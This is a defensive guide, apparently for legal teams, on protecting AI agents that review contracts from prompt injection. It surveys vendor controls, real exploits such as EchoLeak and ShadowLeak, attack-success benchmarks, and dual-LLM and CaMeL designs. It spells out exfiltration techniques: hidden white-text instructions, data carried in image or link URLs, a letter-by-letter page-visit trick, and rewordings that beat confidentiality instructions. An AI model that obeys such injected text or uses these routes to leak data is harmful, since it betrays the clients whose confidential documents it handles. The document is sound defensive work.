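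After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the instruction. A legal department that finds hidden text in a draft faces the same problem, because any agent connected to a colleague's email can read the passage once a lawyer forwards it.

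### How well newer models resist

Anthropic says that model-level defences could not have helped in the January leak either, because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. This is less convincing than it is for the February exercise, because in January the instruction was in an uploaded document, where models are supposed to distrust instructions. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for its main demonstration, and a model that ignored the hidden text would have kept the files safe. A better model would have made a leak less likely but not impossible, since PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records through the same flaw, in a test with a malicious software guide.

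Models have improved since then. Anthropic's May 2026 figures for Opus 4.7 (about 0.1% on single attempts, 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive ones) came from a test by the security company Gray Swan. For Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic published results from a different Gray Swan test, which focuses on instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced the figures. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The gaps are wider when the attacker gets up to 15 attempts:

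| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 5 to 6% for Opus 4.7 come from different tests with different numbers of attempts, so they can't be used to measure how much Anthropic's models improved. The comparison with rivals comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, but a tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for a legal department to ignore when choosing a model.

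Results also depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.8 worked as a coding agent, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. The rate without safeguards is about fourteen times the same model's 0.5% on the Gray Swan test. In a web browser, attackers hijacked it about 31% of the time without safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios, although zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of around 2%. None of these tests involved reviewing a contract written by the opposing party.

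Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the new model is more resistant. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, but *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO* (Tom's Guide) reports that the company still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday knowledge work, which would include most contract review.

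However, the system card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated when tested as an agent in coding and computer use, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. Those requests came from the user rather than from a document, so they resemble the February exercise more than a hidden line in a draft. A model can therefore get better at ignoring a supplier's hidden text and still follow harmful instructions from a deceived paralegal.

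Legal teams that screen large numbers of NDAs may also choose a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. A quarantined workspace doesn't need that ability, so much of the difference may not matter for document review.

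Even a very low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who targets many companies. If someone hid the same instruction in documents sent to 1,000 companies, and attacks on each company's agent succeeded at Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, about two agents would obey it. Whether those companies lost files would depend on what their agents could access and where they could send it.

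## ChatGPT Lockdown Mode: switching off the ways out

Closing the outbound paths in Cowork requires changes to several settings, while OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT closes many such paths with one. Lockdown Mode is off by default. When turned on, it disables or limits functions that let ChatGPT contact the web or outside services. A hidden instruction can still reach the model, because the setting aims to stop only the last step of a theft, when the data would leave.

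OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). On 4 June it extended the mode to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts, which customers buy and manage themselves. In its *ChatGPT release notes* for that day, OpenAI described the mode as available to all logged-in users. By December, OpenAI wrote only that eligible accounts "may" have it, depending on the plan, the workspace and the administrator's settings. A firm should check that the setting appears in its own accounts before building a procedure around it.

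At launch, OpenAI intended the mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that most users did not need it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quotes a June help page where OpenAI said prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". On the December page, OpenAI calls it a known security risk. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommends the mode to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle (quoted in Willison, 2026). Lawyers reviewing an opponent's documents fit that description better than "most users".

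### The restricted functions and the paths they close

| Function | How data could leave | What Lockdown Mode does |
|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | The address of a requested page can contain data from the conversation | Limits ChatGPT to cached pages |
| Images in answers | Loading an image sends its address, and any data in it, to the image's server | Restricts images in ordinary answers and retrieval of images from the web |
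| Deep research | The function opens many pages, and each request can carry data | Disables the function |
| Agent mode | The agent can share files or change settings in accounts the user has signed in to | Disables the function |
| Network access from Canvas code | A program that ChatGPT writes can contact an outside server | Removes the user's option to approve the connection |
| File downloads | The request for a file can carry data in its address | Stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis |

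Browsing and downloads can leak data the same way images can, through text written into a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. The page does not need to exist, and the request can happen in the background while the lawyer reads an ordinary answer.

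In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes that he reported a no-click version of this attack to both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft changed Bing Chat that May so that it generally no longer loaded images, but he found little interest at OpenAI in a fix. Lockdown Mode now restricts images too, but its help page has become less clear about how far. IT Brief Australia reported in February that answers could not include images. The December version of the help page says that ChatGPT "may not display" them, which could mean either that images are blocked or that they might not appear, so an administrator should test whether they do.

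Someone usually has to click a link for it to send data, but PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram make the same kind of request when they fetch a preview of any link in a message. A lawyer who pastes ChatGPT's answer into Slack to get a colleague's opinion could therefore send the data just by posting it. Lockdown Mode cannot control what another app does with a copied link.

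Even with Lockdown Mode off, ChatGPT has some protection against web addresses that could leak data. It automatically opens an address only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An invented address containing a customer's prices would fail this check, and ChatGPT would look for another site or warn the user. OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one.

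An attacker might still get around the check by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent open them in an order that spells out a name. Every address would be public, but the attacker's server would log the order of the visits. Cached browsing prevents this too, because ChatGPT reads copies that OpenAI has already stored and no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

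Researchers have already demonstrated that deep research, which reads many sources to produce a report, can be used to send data out. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes how the researchers Nakibly and Babo hid instructions in white text in an email about a restructuring package. The instructions directed deep research to look up the employee's name and address in their emails and then visit what seemed to be a staff directory, which the attacker controlled. The researchers said the theft would be nearly impossible for a business customer to detect because it left no evidence at the network level. OpenAI has fixed this flaw, but the case suggests that a law firm can't rely on its own network monitoring to detect a leak from a cloud service.

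Agent mode can do harm in more ways because it can act in the user's accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warns that once the user signs the agent in to websites or enables apps, it can read emails and files and share them. Disabling agent mode closes those paths, but on 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched another agent, ChatGPT Work, which carries out long tasks across connected apps and files. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, users report that agent mode has disappeared from their menus, and one wonders whether Work has absorbed it. The December help page for Lockdown Mode does not mention Work, so administrators should not assume that the mode covers it and should withhold access to Work from contract reviewers.

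The restriction on Canvas, an editor in which ChatGPT writes documents and small programs, matters less now because OpenAI removed Canvas from GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and kept it in older models only for a limited time. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that its sandbox normally detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. With Lockdown Mode on, the user can't give that consent, so a hurried lawyer can't approve the wrong request.

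### What stays on

Lockdown Mode leaves manual uploads, memory and conversation sharing unchanged. It also doesn't affect whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models, which the user or administrator controls elsewhere.

Contract review needs uploads but not memory from other work, which ChatGPT's projects can exclude. With project-only memory, ChatGPT can draw on other conversations in the same project but not on memories from outside it, and it keeps the project's information out of memory elsewhere. OpenAI applies this setting to every shared project, and ChatGPT Work is unavailable in projects that use it. A shared project for each negotiation would therefore close two gaps that Lockdown Mode leaves open. Staff would still need a rule on sharing conversations, since a link to a chat about the draft may also reveal the customer's playbook.

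Lockdown Mode doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex now shares a desktop app with ordinary chat, so a lawyer could take the same draft outside the restrictions by switching from chat to Codex. Codex's network settings include an allowlist and a choice of which types of request to permit. An administrator could allow requests that fetch pages and block those that upload data, but a fetch request can still send text out as part of the page's address.

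The Codex setting carries an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI introduced together with Lockdown Mode. OpenAI applies it to a short list of functions whose dangers the industry has not yet fully addressed. In Codex, the label comes with an explanation of what network access changes, what risks it may bring and when it is appropriate, but it doesn't block anything. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a function once protections are good enough for general use, but that standard may still be too low for privileged documents.

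### Roles and apps in managed workspaces

In a managed workspace, such as an Enterprise account, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns members or groups to it. The role's restrictions override permissions from other roles. If a partner in the Lockdown Mode role also has a role that allows deep research, deep research stays off until a workspace owner removes the partner from the Lockdown Mode role.

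Unlike a quarantined workspace, which covers a set of documents, the role covers people. A paralegal with the role is restricted even on harmless tasks, while a colleague without it can upload the supplier's draft to an ordinary chat with live browsing. The firm therefore has to assign the role to everyone who may open outside drafts, or send all those drafts to a small team that has it.

In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable apps, OpenAI's name for connectors. A lawyer in the Lockdown role could still have a connected mailbox that can send email, and the supplier's hidden line could cause ChatGPT to use it. OpenAI advises administrators to enable only the trusted apps and actions that members need, and rates read actions as less risky than write actions. Contract review needs no apps, so the administrator can remove them all from the role.

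OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* describe controls that make this easier. Since October 2026, administrators have been able to disable a plugin for a particular role and edit up to 25 plugins at once. A plugin and its app connection have separate permissions, so the administrator has to check both. ChatGPT's file library also needs attention because it now lists files from connected services such as SharePoint and Box. A lawyer who attaches one of these files may think they are uploading it, even though it depends on a connector.

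### The off switch for a single chat

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode restricts apps without an administrator's help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that the mode blocked live connectors and all write actions but allowed connectors that searched data already copied to OpenAI. Under the looser December wording, the mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections". A small firm should therefore also disconnect its apps.

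Users of these accounts can also turn the mode off for one chat by selecting a label beside the message box. They are most likely to do this when a restriction blocks something they need, which may happen halfway through a review. For example, a lawyer who has uploaded the supplier's draft may then want the latest version of a regulation. If the lawyer turns the mode off in that chat, ChatGPT regains live browsing while the hidden line and the playbook are in the conversation. It would be safer to leave the review locked and look up the regulation in a new chat without either document.

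OpenAI describes the switch under personal and self-serve accounts, but the FAQ on the same page repeats the instructions without that limit. Administrators of a managed workspace should test whether members in a Lockdown role can use the switch. For a small firm, the mode is more a personal habit than an enforced policy, because each lawyer decides whether to keep it on.

### What legal work loses

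The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* argues that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, but that people with sensitive data should accept the loss. Contract review loses much less, because manual uploads still work.

Lockdown Mode hampers legal research more, because cached results may be missing or out of date. ChatGPT could describe a rule that a regulator has since changed, so a lawyer would have to confirm the current text at an official source. Without deep research, the lawyer also can't get a quick survey of how courts have interpreted an unusual indemnity. An unrestricted chat can do that survey if the question leaves out the parties, the price and the supplier's wording.

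Losing a live document store matters when a draft depends on earlier agreements. Synced connectors once let ChatGPT search a stored copy of the firm's files without contacting the outside service for each query. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI retired the administrator-managed version and directed customers to real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. The December help page still mentions administrator-managed indexed sources but says availability depends on the workspace. Unless OpenAI confirms that a firm can use one, the firm has to upload the earlier agreements by hand or accept a live connector.

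### Evidence that the restrictions work

Willison welcomed the mode because its restrictions are deterministic. They don't depend on an AI system judging whether a request looks dangerous, so an attacker can't get a disabled function to run by manipulating the model. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker, which is hard to dispute given OpenAI's reasons for building the mode. The Decoder called it "a band-aid, not a fix" because models still follow hidden instructions. Both descriptions are fair, and a legal department can use the mode before that problem is solved.

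These assessments concern the design, and neither reports an attack on the finished product. OpenAI's announcement and help page also don't give a success rate for attacks with the mode on. Experiments on other agents offer indirect support. *Silent Egress* (2026) added a rule to an agent's instructions to treat web content as data and never follow commands in it. The attack's success rate fell by only a third, to 66.7%. Network controls worked better when the attacker's address was clearly outside the permitted set, but the Cowork leak in January went through an address that Anthropic had approved.

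*The Framing Gap* (2026) helps explain the difference. A model told not to disclose secrets may still send one if a hidden instruction presents the transfer as part of the task. A filter that searches outgoing text for the secret can miss it if the model encodes it first. A restriction on destinations doesn't depend on detecting the hidden instruction or the secret, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the instruction.

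Lockdown Mode has the same advantage, but only for the paths it closes. OpenAI says the mode does not guarantee that data cannot be exfiltrated, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. A firm can remove the apps itself. For the other two risks, the firm relies on OpenAI to extend the restrictions as ChatGPT gains functions, and on its own administrator to check them after each major release.

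## Read-only access in Cowork, ChatGPT and Amazon Quick

Some legal work needs a live connection to files outside the workspace, such as a clause library that changes every week or a data room with hundreds of agreements. A team that can't upload these files by hand may keep the connection but make it read-only. People use "read-only" for at least three arrangements, which protect against different risks.

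With a read-only folder, the agent can open the files but not change them, so a hidden instruction can't make it rewrite a renewal date or delete a signed amendment. But the agent can still copy what it reads to another location. In the January attack on Cowork, Claude uploaded a copy of the loan estimate and didn't need to alter the original, so a read-only folder would not have prevented the theft.

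A read-only connector lets the agent search a service and fetch content from it, but not send, edit or delete anything there. If a lawyer connects a mailbox this way, the supplier's hidden line can't make the agent email prices to anyone. But the agent can still find the prices in old messages and might send them out another way.

A text-only agent has no tools and can only answer from the documents in the conversation. An agent in a quarantined workspace is similar, although it may also run code in a sandbox. The answer can still mislead the lawyer, and it can leak data if the lawyer's app loads an image linked in it.

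### Folder modes in Cowork

Anthropic's engineering account from May 2026 describes three modes for the folders a user shares with Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. A legal team might make its folder of signed contracts read-only and let Claude save marked-up drafts in a second folder where it can't delete anything. An agent that can write to a file can presumably still erase its contents, so a team that uses the no-delete mode still needs backups.

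Folder limits also depend on the software checking the right path. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder elsewhere on the computer. Suppose Claude may read only the "Supplier review" folder, but that folder contains a link named "Annexes" that points to the archive of all supplier contracts. If the software checks the path before following the link, the path looks like it is inside "Supplier review", and Claude can read the whole archive. The software has to follow the link first and then check the location. Read-only mode would not prevent this, because an attacker who wants the prices in those contracts only needs Claude to read them.

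Anthropic's current help pages for cloud sessions don't mention the three modes. In a cloud session, Claude reaches local files through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. Anthropic says each request for a local file is checked against the user's permissions, but doesn't say whether those permissions can include a read-only mode. In its safety guidance, Anthropic warns that Claude can read, write and permanently delete the files it has access to. The closest current match to the no-delete mode is a prompt before any permanent deletion, but a hurried user can approve the deletion.

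Read-only folders still exist in the version of Claude Desktop for third-party platforms. Administrators can list the folders that users may attach and mark any of them, such as a shared reference folder, as read-only. The software follows symbolic links before checking the path. However, Anthropic warns that marking a user's home folder read-only prevents changes in Cowork but not in coding sessions in the same app. In the standard enterprise app, administrators can limit which folders users connect, but there is no restriction by default. Before relying on a read-only folder, an administrator should open a cloud session and ask Claude to change a harmless file in it.

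A Project may be simpler. According to Anthropic, Cowork uses a project's files as context but won't change the project's contents. For a clause library, this gives the main benefit of a read-only folder without connecting anyone's computer, but someone has to upload each new version.

Folder limits don't apply to computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in applications on the user's screen. Claude can use an application the user has approved to open, change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the deletion prompt doesn't cover this. Folder limits also don't apply to tool servers that plugins install on the computer, because these run with the same permissions as any other program. A team that relies on a read-only folder should turn off both computer use and these tool servers.

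### ChatGPT's separate settings for actions and prompts

To make an app read-only in ChatGPT, an administrator enables its read actions and leaves its write actions off under a control called Actions. The administrator could easily mistake a different setting, "Allow read actions", for read-only access. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that this setting only determines when ChatGPT asks the user. With it, ChatGPT reads from the app without asking but asks before making a change, so a lawyer can still approve an email to the supplier.

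Apps gain new actions over time, and the administrator can choose to enable all of them, only the new read actions, or none. For contract review, it is safer to enable none, since even a new read action might give access to a collection of documents that nobody has assessed. This choice doesn't affect actions that are already on, so the administrator has to review those separately. Some apps have no action settings. If such an app can write, a team that needs read-only access has to leave the whole app off.

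Microsoft's apps allow a second safeguard, because some actions in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint need permissions that an administrator of the company's Microsoft account must grant. If the company never grants permission to send mail, a mistake in ChatGPT's settings should not be enough to let the agent send it. The administrator has to leave that permission out while preparing the request in ChatGPT, because Microsoft's final screen only lets them accept or cancel the whole request.

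None of this reduces the number of files the agent can read. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that the prompt settings do not change access in the connected service, so even a read-only connector can read every file the lawyer can open there.

Small firms may also start with more access than large ones, because apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, while new Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set. The prompt settings apply only to ordinary conversations. Members of an organisation can build Workspace Agents for particular tasks, and the builder chooses which app actions are available and when the agent asks for approval. A firm that has made its apps read-only in chat should also check each of these agents.

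### Amazon Quick's changing access levels

While Amazon Quick's desktop app was in preview, users could set each built-in tool to Full Access, Read Only or Ask Each Time. Full Access let Quick read and write without asking, and Ask Each Time required confirmation for every operation. Under AWS's definition, Read Only let Quick read data through a tool but not modify, write or delete it.

AWS's *Settings*, a guide from July 2026, lists ten read operations for files, such as opening a PDF and searching a folder, and six write operations: writing, editing, moving, copying, deleting and creating a folder. Copying leaves the original unchanged, but if Quick copied a privileged memo into a folder that the company shares with the supplier, the supplier could read it.

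The app left preview on 9 September 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick desktop app is now generally available on macOS and Windows* (2026). AWS's *System tools* now lists the levels as Always Allow, Ask Each Time and Always Deny. It no longer includes Read Only, but a user can recreate that level by allowing a tool's read operations and denying each write operation. This takes more care than choosing one level, because write operations ask for approval by default, so any the user overlooks will still run if someone clicks "yes". Firms should also update instructions written during the preview, because a lawyer who can't find "Read Only" might choose "Always Allow", which permits writing too.

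Changes to these settings take effect immediately, even in conversations already under way, so a lawyer who finds a strange passage in a draft can cut off a tool at once. Cowork's network settings don't allow this.

The owner of a connector to a cloud service can disable individual actions, and users can't turn them back on. A firm can use this to enforce read-only access instead of relying on each lawyer's settings. But users can also add their own local connectors. AWS says administrators can forbid these altogether but can't see which ones a user has added.

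Quick may also keep some of what it reads. The July guide describes a per-folder option that extracts names and relationships from the files into the user's "knowledge graph", which the assistant can use later. The supplier's draft could therefore affect later sessions even if Quick never changes a file. This option should stay off for any folder that holds outside documents.

### How read access contributes to a leak

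OpenAI's advice on apps for Lockdown Mode uses the computer security terms "source", for something that supplies confidential data, and "sink", for a place where the data can reach an attacker. A mailbox is a source when the agent searches it and a sink when the agent sends an email. Stealing data requires both, but they can be in different services. For example, an agent could find a rival's price through a read-only mailbox connector and then include it in a web search.

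OpenAI ranks app actions by the risk that they will contribute to a leak. The ratings below are OpenAI's, with examples from contract review:

| Action | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High | Searching an unfamiliar clause database |
| Writing through a trusted app where outsiders might see the result | High | Commenting on a document the supplier can open |
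| Writing through a trusted app where only trusted people can see the result | Medium, but higher than reading | Saving a note in the legal team's private folder |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium | Opening last year's agreement in the company's SharePoint |
| Searching an index that an administrator manages | Medium | Searching stored copies of the clause library |

OpenAI does not rate any of these actions as low risk. Reading through a trusted app is a weaker sink than writing because it changes nothing an attacker could see. But it is still a source, and the agent can leak what it finds through another path. An administrator who approves each app separately could therefore allow actions that look acceptable individually but are dangerous together.

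A read request can also be a sink, because the service's operator receives the query or the address of the requested page. If an agent searches an outside legal database for "liability cap, will accept six months' fees", the database's operator learns that the customer would accept that cap. The same search in the company's own SharePoint reveals much less, since Microsoft already stores the company's documents there. With an untrusted app, a hidden instruction could make the agent use whole passages of the playbook as search terms. This is probably why OpenAI puts even reading through such an app in its highest category.

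Searching a stored index avoids some of this. A firm that still has such an index has to restrict its contents separately, because limits on an app's live actions may not apply to them.

Quick's old Read Only level would probably not have stopped a web search, which doesn't modify, write or delete anything in the ordinary sense. AWS sends these requests from its own servers, so they don't pass through the customer's firewall. Administrators can turn off web search and page fetching for their users. File downloads also send out a web address, but each user controls their own, so a firm that wants to block them has to make sure every reviewer denies the download operation.

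The agent may also be able to read more than the lawyer who uses it. In Quick, a knowledge base (a searchable collection of documents) enforces permissions on individual documents only if its creator chose that option at the start, and nobody can add it later. Automated workflows sign in with a service account instead of the lawyer's own, so a read-only workflow that summarises supplier contracts overnight might have access to files that the lawyer who set it up can't open.

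### EchoLeak: a leak without a write action

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Aim's researchers showed that an outsider could get confidential data out of Copilot by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything.

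The attack worked because Copilot could read the outsider's email alongside the employee's confidential files. Instructions in the email could make Copilot send out some data from those files through the address of an image in its answer. Copilot didn't have to send a message or edit a file, so turning off its write actions would not have stopped the leak. Keeping outsiders' emails away from Copilot or blocking images in its answers would have stopped it.

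According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, the attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and a control that removed links. The request then went to a Microsoft address that the software's security policy approved, and a Microsoft service at that address fetched the attacker's address. As in the Cowork leak, approving a familiar address also approved a function that an outsider could use.

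The employee's access limits didn't help either, because the employee was entitled to see the files. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. David C's rule of reducing a model's privileges to those of the outside party would also have prevented that.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed it on its own systems and told customers they did not need to do anything. But for about four months, customers had relied on a service with a serious flaw they didn't know about.

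Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak to steal data. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw and Microsoft's statement that attackers had not exploited it. Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the service, but it also has an interest in reassuring customers, who would have had difficulty checking the statement. The repair covered only Copilot, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

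### When read-only access is enough

A clause library written by the company's own lawyers is a good candidate for read-only access. Outsiders can't add text to it, and the company may already have sent much of it to suppliers in drafts. The agent can look up the current wording of an indemnity while it reviews a new draft, but it can't damage the library. This is a reasonable compromise if web search, other connectors and remote images are off, so that the agent has no other outbound path.

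The library still needs preparation. Lawyers often copy clauses from signed contracts, and a document from a supplier may contain old comments or hidden text. Someone should also remove notes on fallback positions, so that a hidden instruction in the new draft can't make the agent include them in its proposed wording.

A live mailbox is a poor choice of source to connect to the agent, even with every write action turned off. It may hold other suppliers' prices and privileged advice, and anyone who knows the lawyer's address can add text to it. If the agent can read both the supplier's draft and the mailbox, instructions in the draft or in an email can lead it to leak this information through a single overlooked outbound path. Asking the lawyer to approve each search would add little protection, because people stop reading frequent approval requests and a search of old emails looks like a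 normal part of the review.

Documents that the other side discloses in a lawsuit are harder to classify. Smith, of the law firm Lewis Silkin, observes in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (2026) that most of them date from before anyone expected a dispute, so the people who wrote them had no reason to include instructions for a reviewer's software. Smith sees the real risk in material created once a lawsuit was expected. A firm could therefore allow read-only search across the older documents and review later letters and witness statements in quarantine. But an old date doesn't prove that a file is safe, since someone could add hidden text before handing it over.

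Read-only access also suits a large data room, but many data rooms show the seller which documents each bidder has opened. If the agent opens every file about one patent, the seller may infer that the patent worries the buyer. The buyer can partly hide its concerns by having the agent read whole folders instead of picking out files. The buyer should also keep its valuation and negotiating limits out of the session, so that a hidden instruction in one of the seller's documents can't make the agent reveal them in its search terms.

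## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Even with a read-only connector, the model that reads the supplier's draft also decides what to do next. The dual-LLM pattern splits this work between two large language models (LLMs). One plans the task and has the tools but never sees text from outsiders, while the other reads that text and has no tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the design for assistants that have to act on email and other outside content. A quarantined workspace doesn't allow the assistant to take such actions.

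Willison calls the two models "privileged" and "quarantined", but "planner" and "reader" describe their roles more directly. A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that passes material between the models and runs the tools.

### From the supplier's draft to the contract register

Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to find the liability cap in the supplier's draft and file it in the company's contract register. The planner receives only this request, and the work then goes as follows:

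1. The planner tells the controller to open the draft and store it under the name DRAFT. The controller does so and reports back only that DRAFT exists.
2. The planner asks for the liability cap in DRAFT. The controller sends the reader that question together with the full text of the draft.
3. The reader answers "six months' fees". The controller stores the answer under the name CAP and tells the planner that it is ready.
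4. The planner tells the controller to write CAP into the supplier's entry in the register. The controller replaces the name with the actual words as it makes the change.

The planner refers to the draft and the cap by name, without reading their contents. The supplier's hidden line reaches the reader, which may try to follow it but can't search the cloud storage or send mail. The planner can do both but never receives the line. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for one version of the design.

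All of this assumes that the lawyer's request contains no hostile text. The planner treats whatever the user types as trusted, and Willison warns that the defence fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. For example, if the supplier's covering email included a ready-made prompt and the lawyer pasted it in, the prompt would go straight to the model with the tools.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a variant for large collections, in which a separate reader handles each document. An agent collecting expiry dates from two hundred leases would start two hundred readers, each returning one date. A hidden instruction in one lease could falsify that lease's date but not the others. If a single agent read all the leases in one conversation, the same instruction could distort every answer, even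 in a quarantined workspace.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The planner can't check content it never receives. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. Hidden text in the notes could make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner would then follow its plan exactly but send the document to the attacker.

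Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to deal with it. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program records where each value came from, so an address taken from the untrusted notes is also untrusted. Before a tool runs, the software checks these records against a policy. For example, it might send mail to a known address automatically but ask the user before sending to an unfamiliar one.

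A legal department could use such a policy to let the agent copy a cap from a supplier's draft into the register, but block any email to a supplier that contains text from the playbook. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden. Rules that ask the user for approval also bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

CaMeL could also help keep contracts confidential. Reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the firm's own computers could do the reading. The planner's provider would then see the lawyer's request but not the contract. The firm would need to check that the smaller model reads contracts accurately enough.

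### Rahman and Kim's experiment

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim compared a simple planner/reader split with other defences. They gave an agent a fake secret in its context and a harmless task, such as summarising a web page. The agent's instructions allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted address. Its tools recorded what it tried to send but didn't send anything.

Each trial had two runs, one with a clean page and one with a page containing an injected instruction. An attack succeeded only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the injected run, by sending it to an untrusted address or including it in its reply. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with four small open models. Most combinations of model and attack had 10 or 20 trials.

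GPT-4o resisted all ten types of plainly worded attack, with no leaks in 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then reworded one type in eight ways and compared defences against the new versions:

| Defence | Model | Trials in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidentiality instruction | GPT-4o | 31.9% (51 of 160) |
| Broad instruction not to reveal the secret "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% (0 of 120) |
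| List of forbidden actions without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 48.8% (39 of 80) |
| No separation of page and instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for the page | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a method of training models to ignore injected instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
| Planner/reader split | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% (0 of 80) |
| Closed list of destinations | Any | 0% by construction |

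The broad instruction worked as well as the split in this test, but its success depended on a single phrase. The ordinary instruction prevented few leaks, since removing it raised the leak rate only to 38.1%. A law firm that writes "never disclose the playbook" into its agent's instructions can't tell in advance which wording will prevent leaks.

The two zeros at the bottom of the table follow from the designs. The closed list blocks every address except the trusted one, and the researchers counted a leak only when the secret was sent to some other address. In the split design, the model that read the page never had the secret. The paper also mentions one slip by the planner in 100 runs, which doesn't fit the zero it reports for the plainly worded attacks. The failures are more informative. Labelling the page as outside content and training the model to resist injections both left a large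 leak rate, because the same model still held the secret and could send it.

The percentages are rough. In the same test, GPT-4o leaked 51 times out of 160 in one run and 64 times in another. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. When the researchers tried some of the reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product, the attacks failed in all 48 valid trials, and the researchers couldn't tell why. However, success varied from 0 to 100% between wordings of the same attack, and an attacker who tried three wordings of one effective attack had about a 96% chance that at least one would work.

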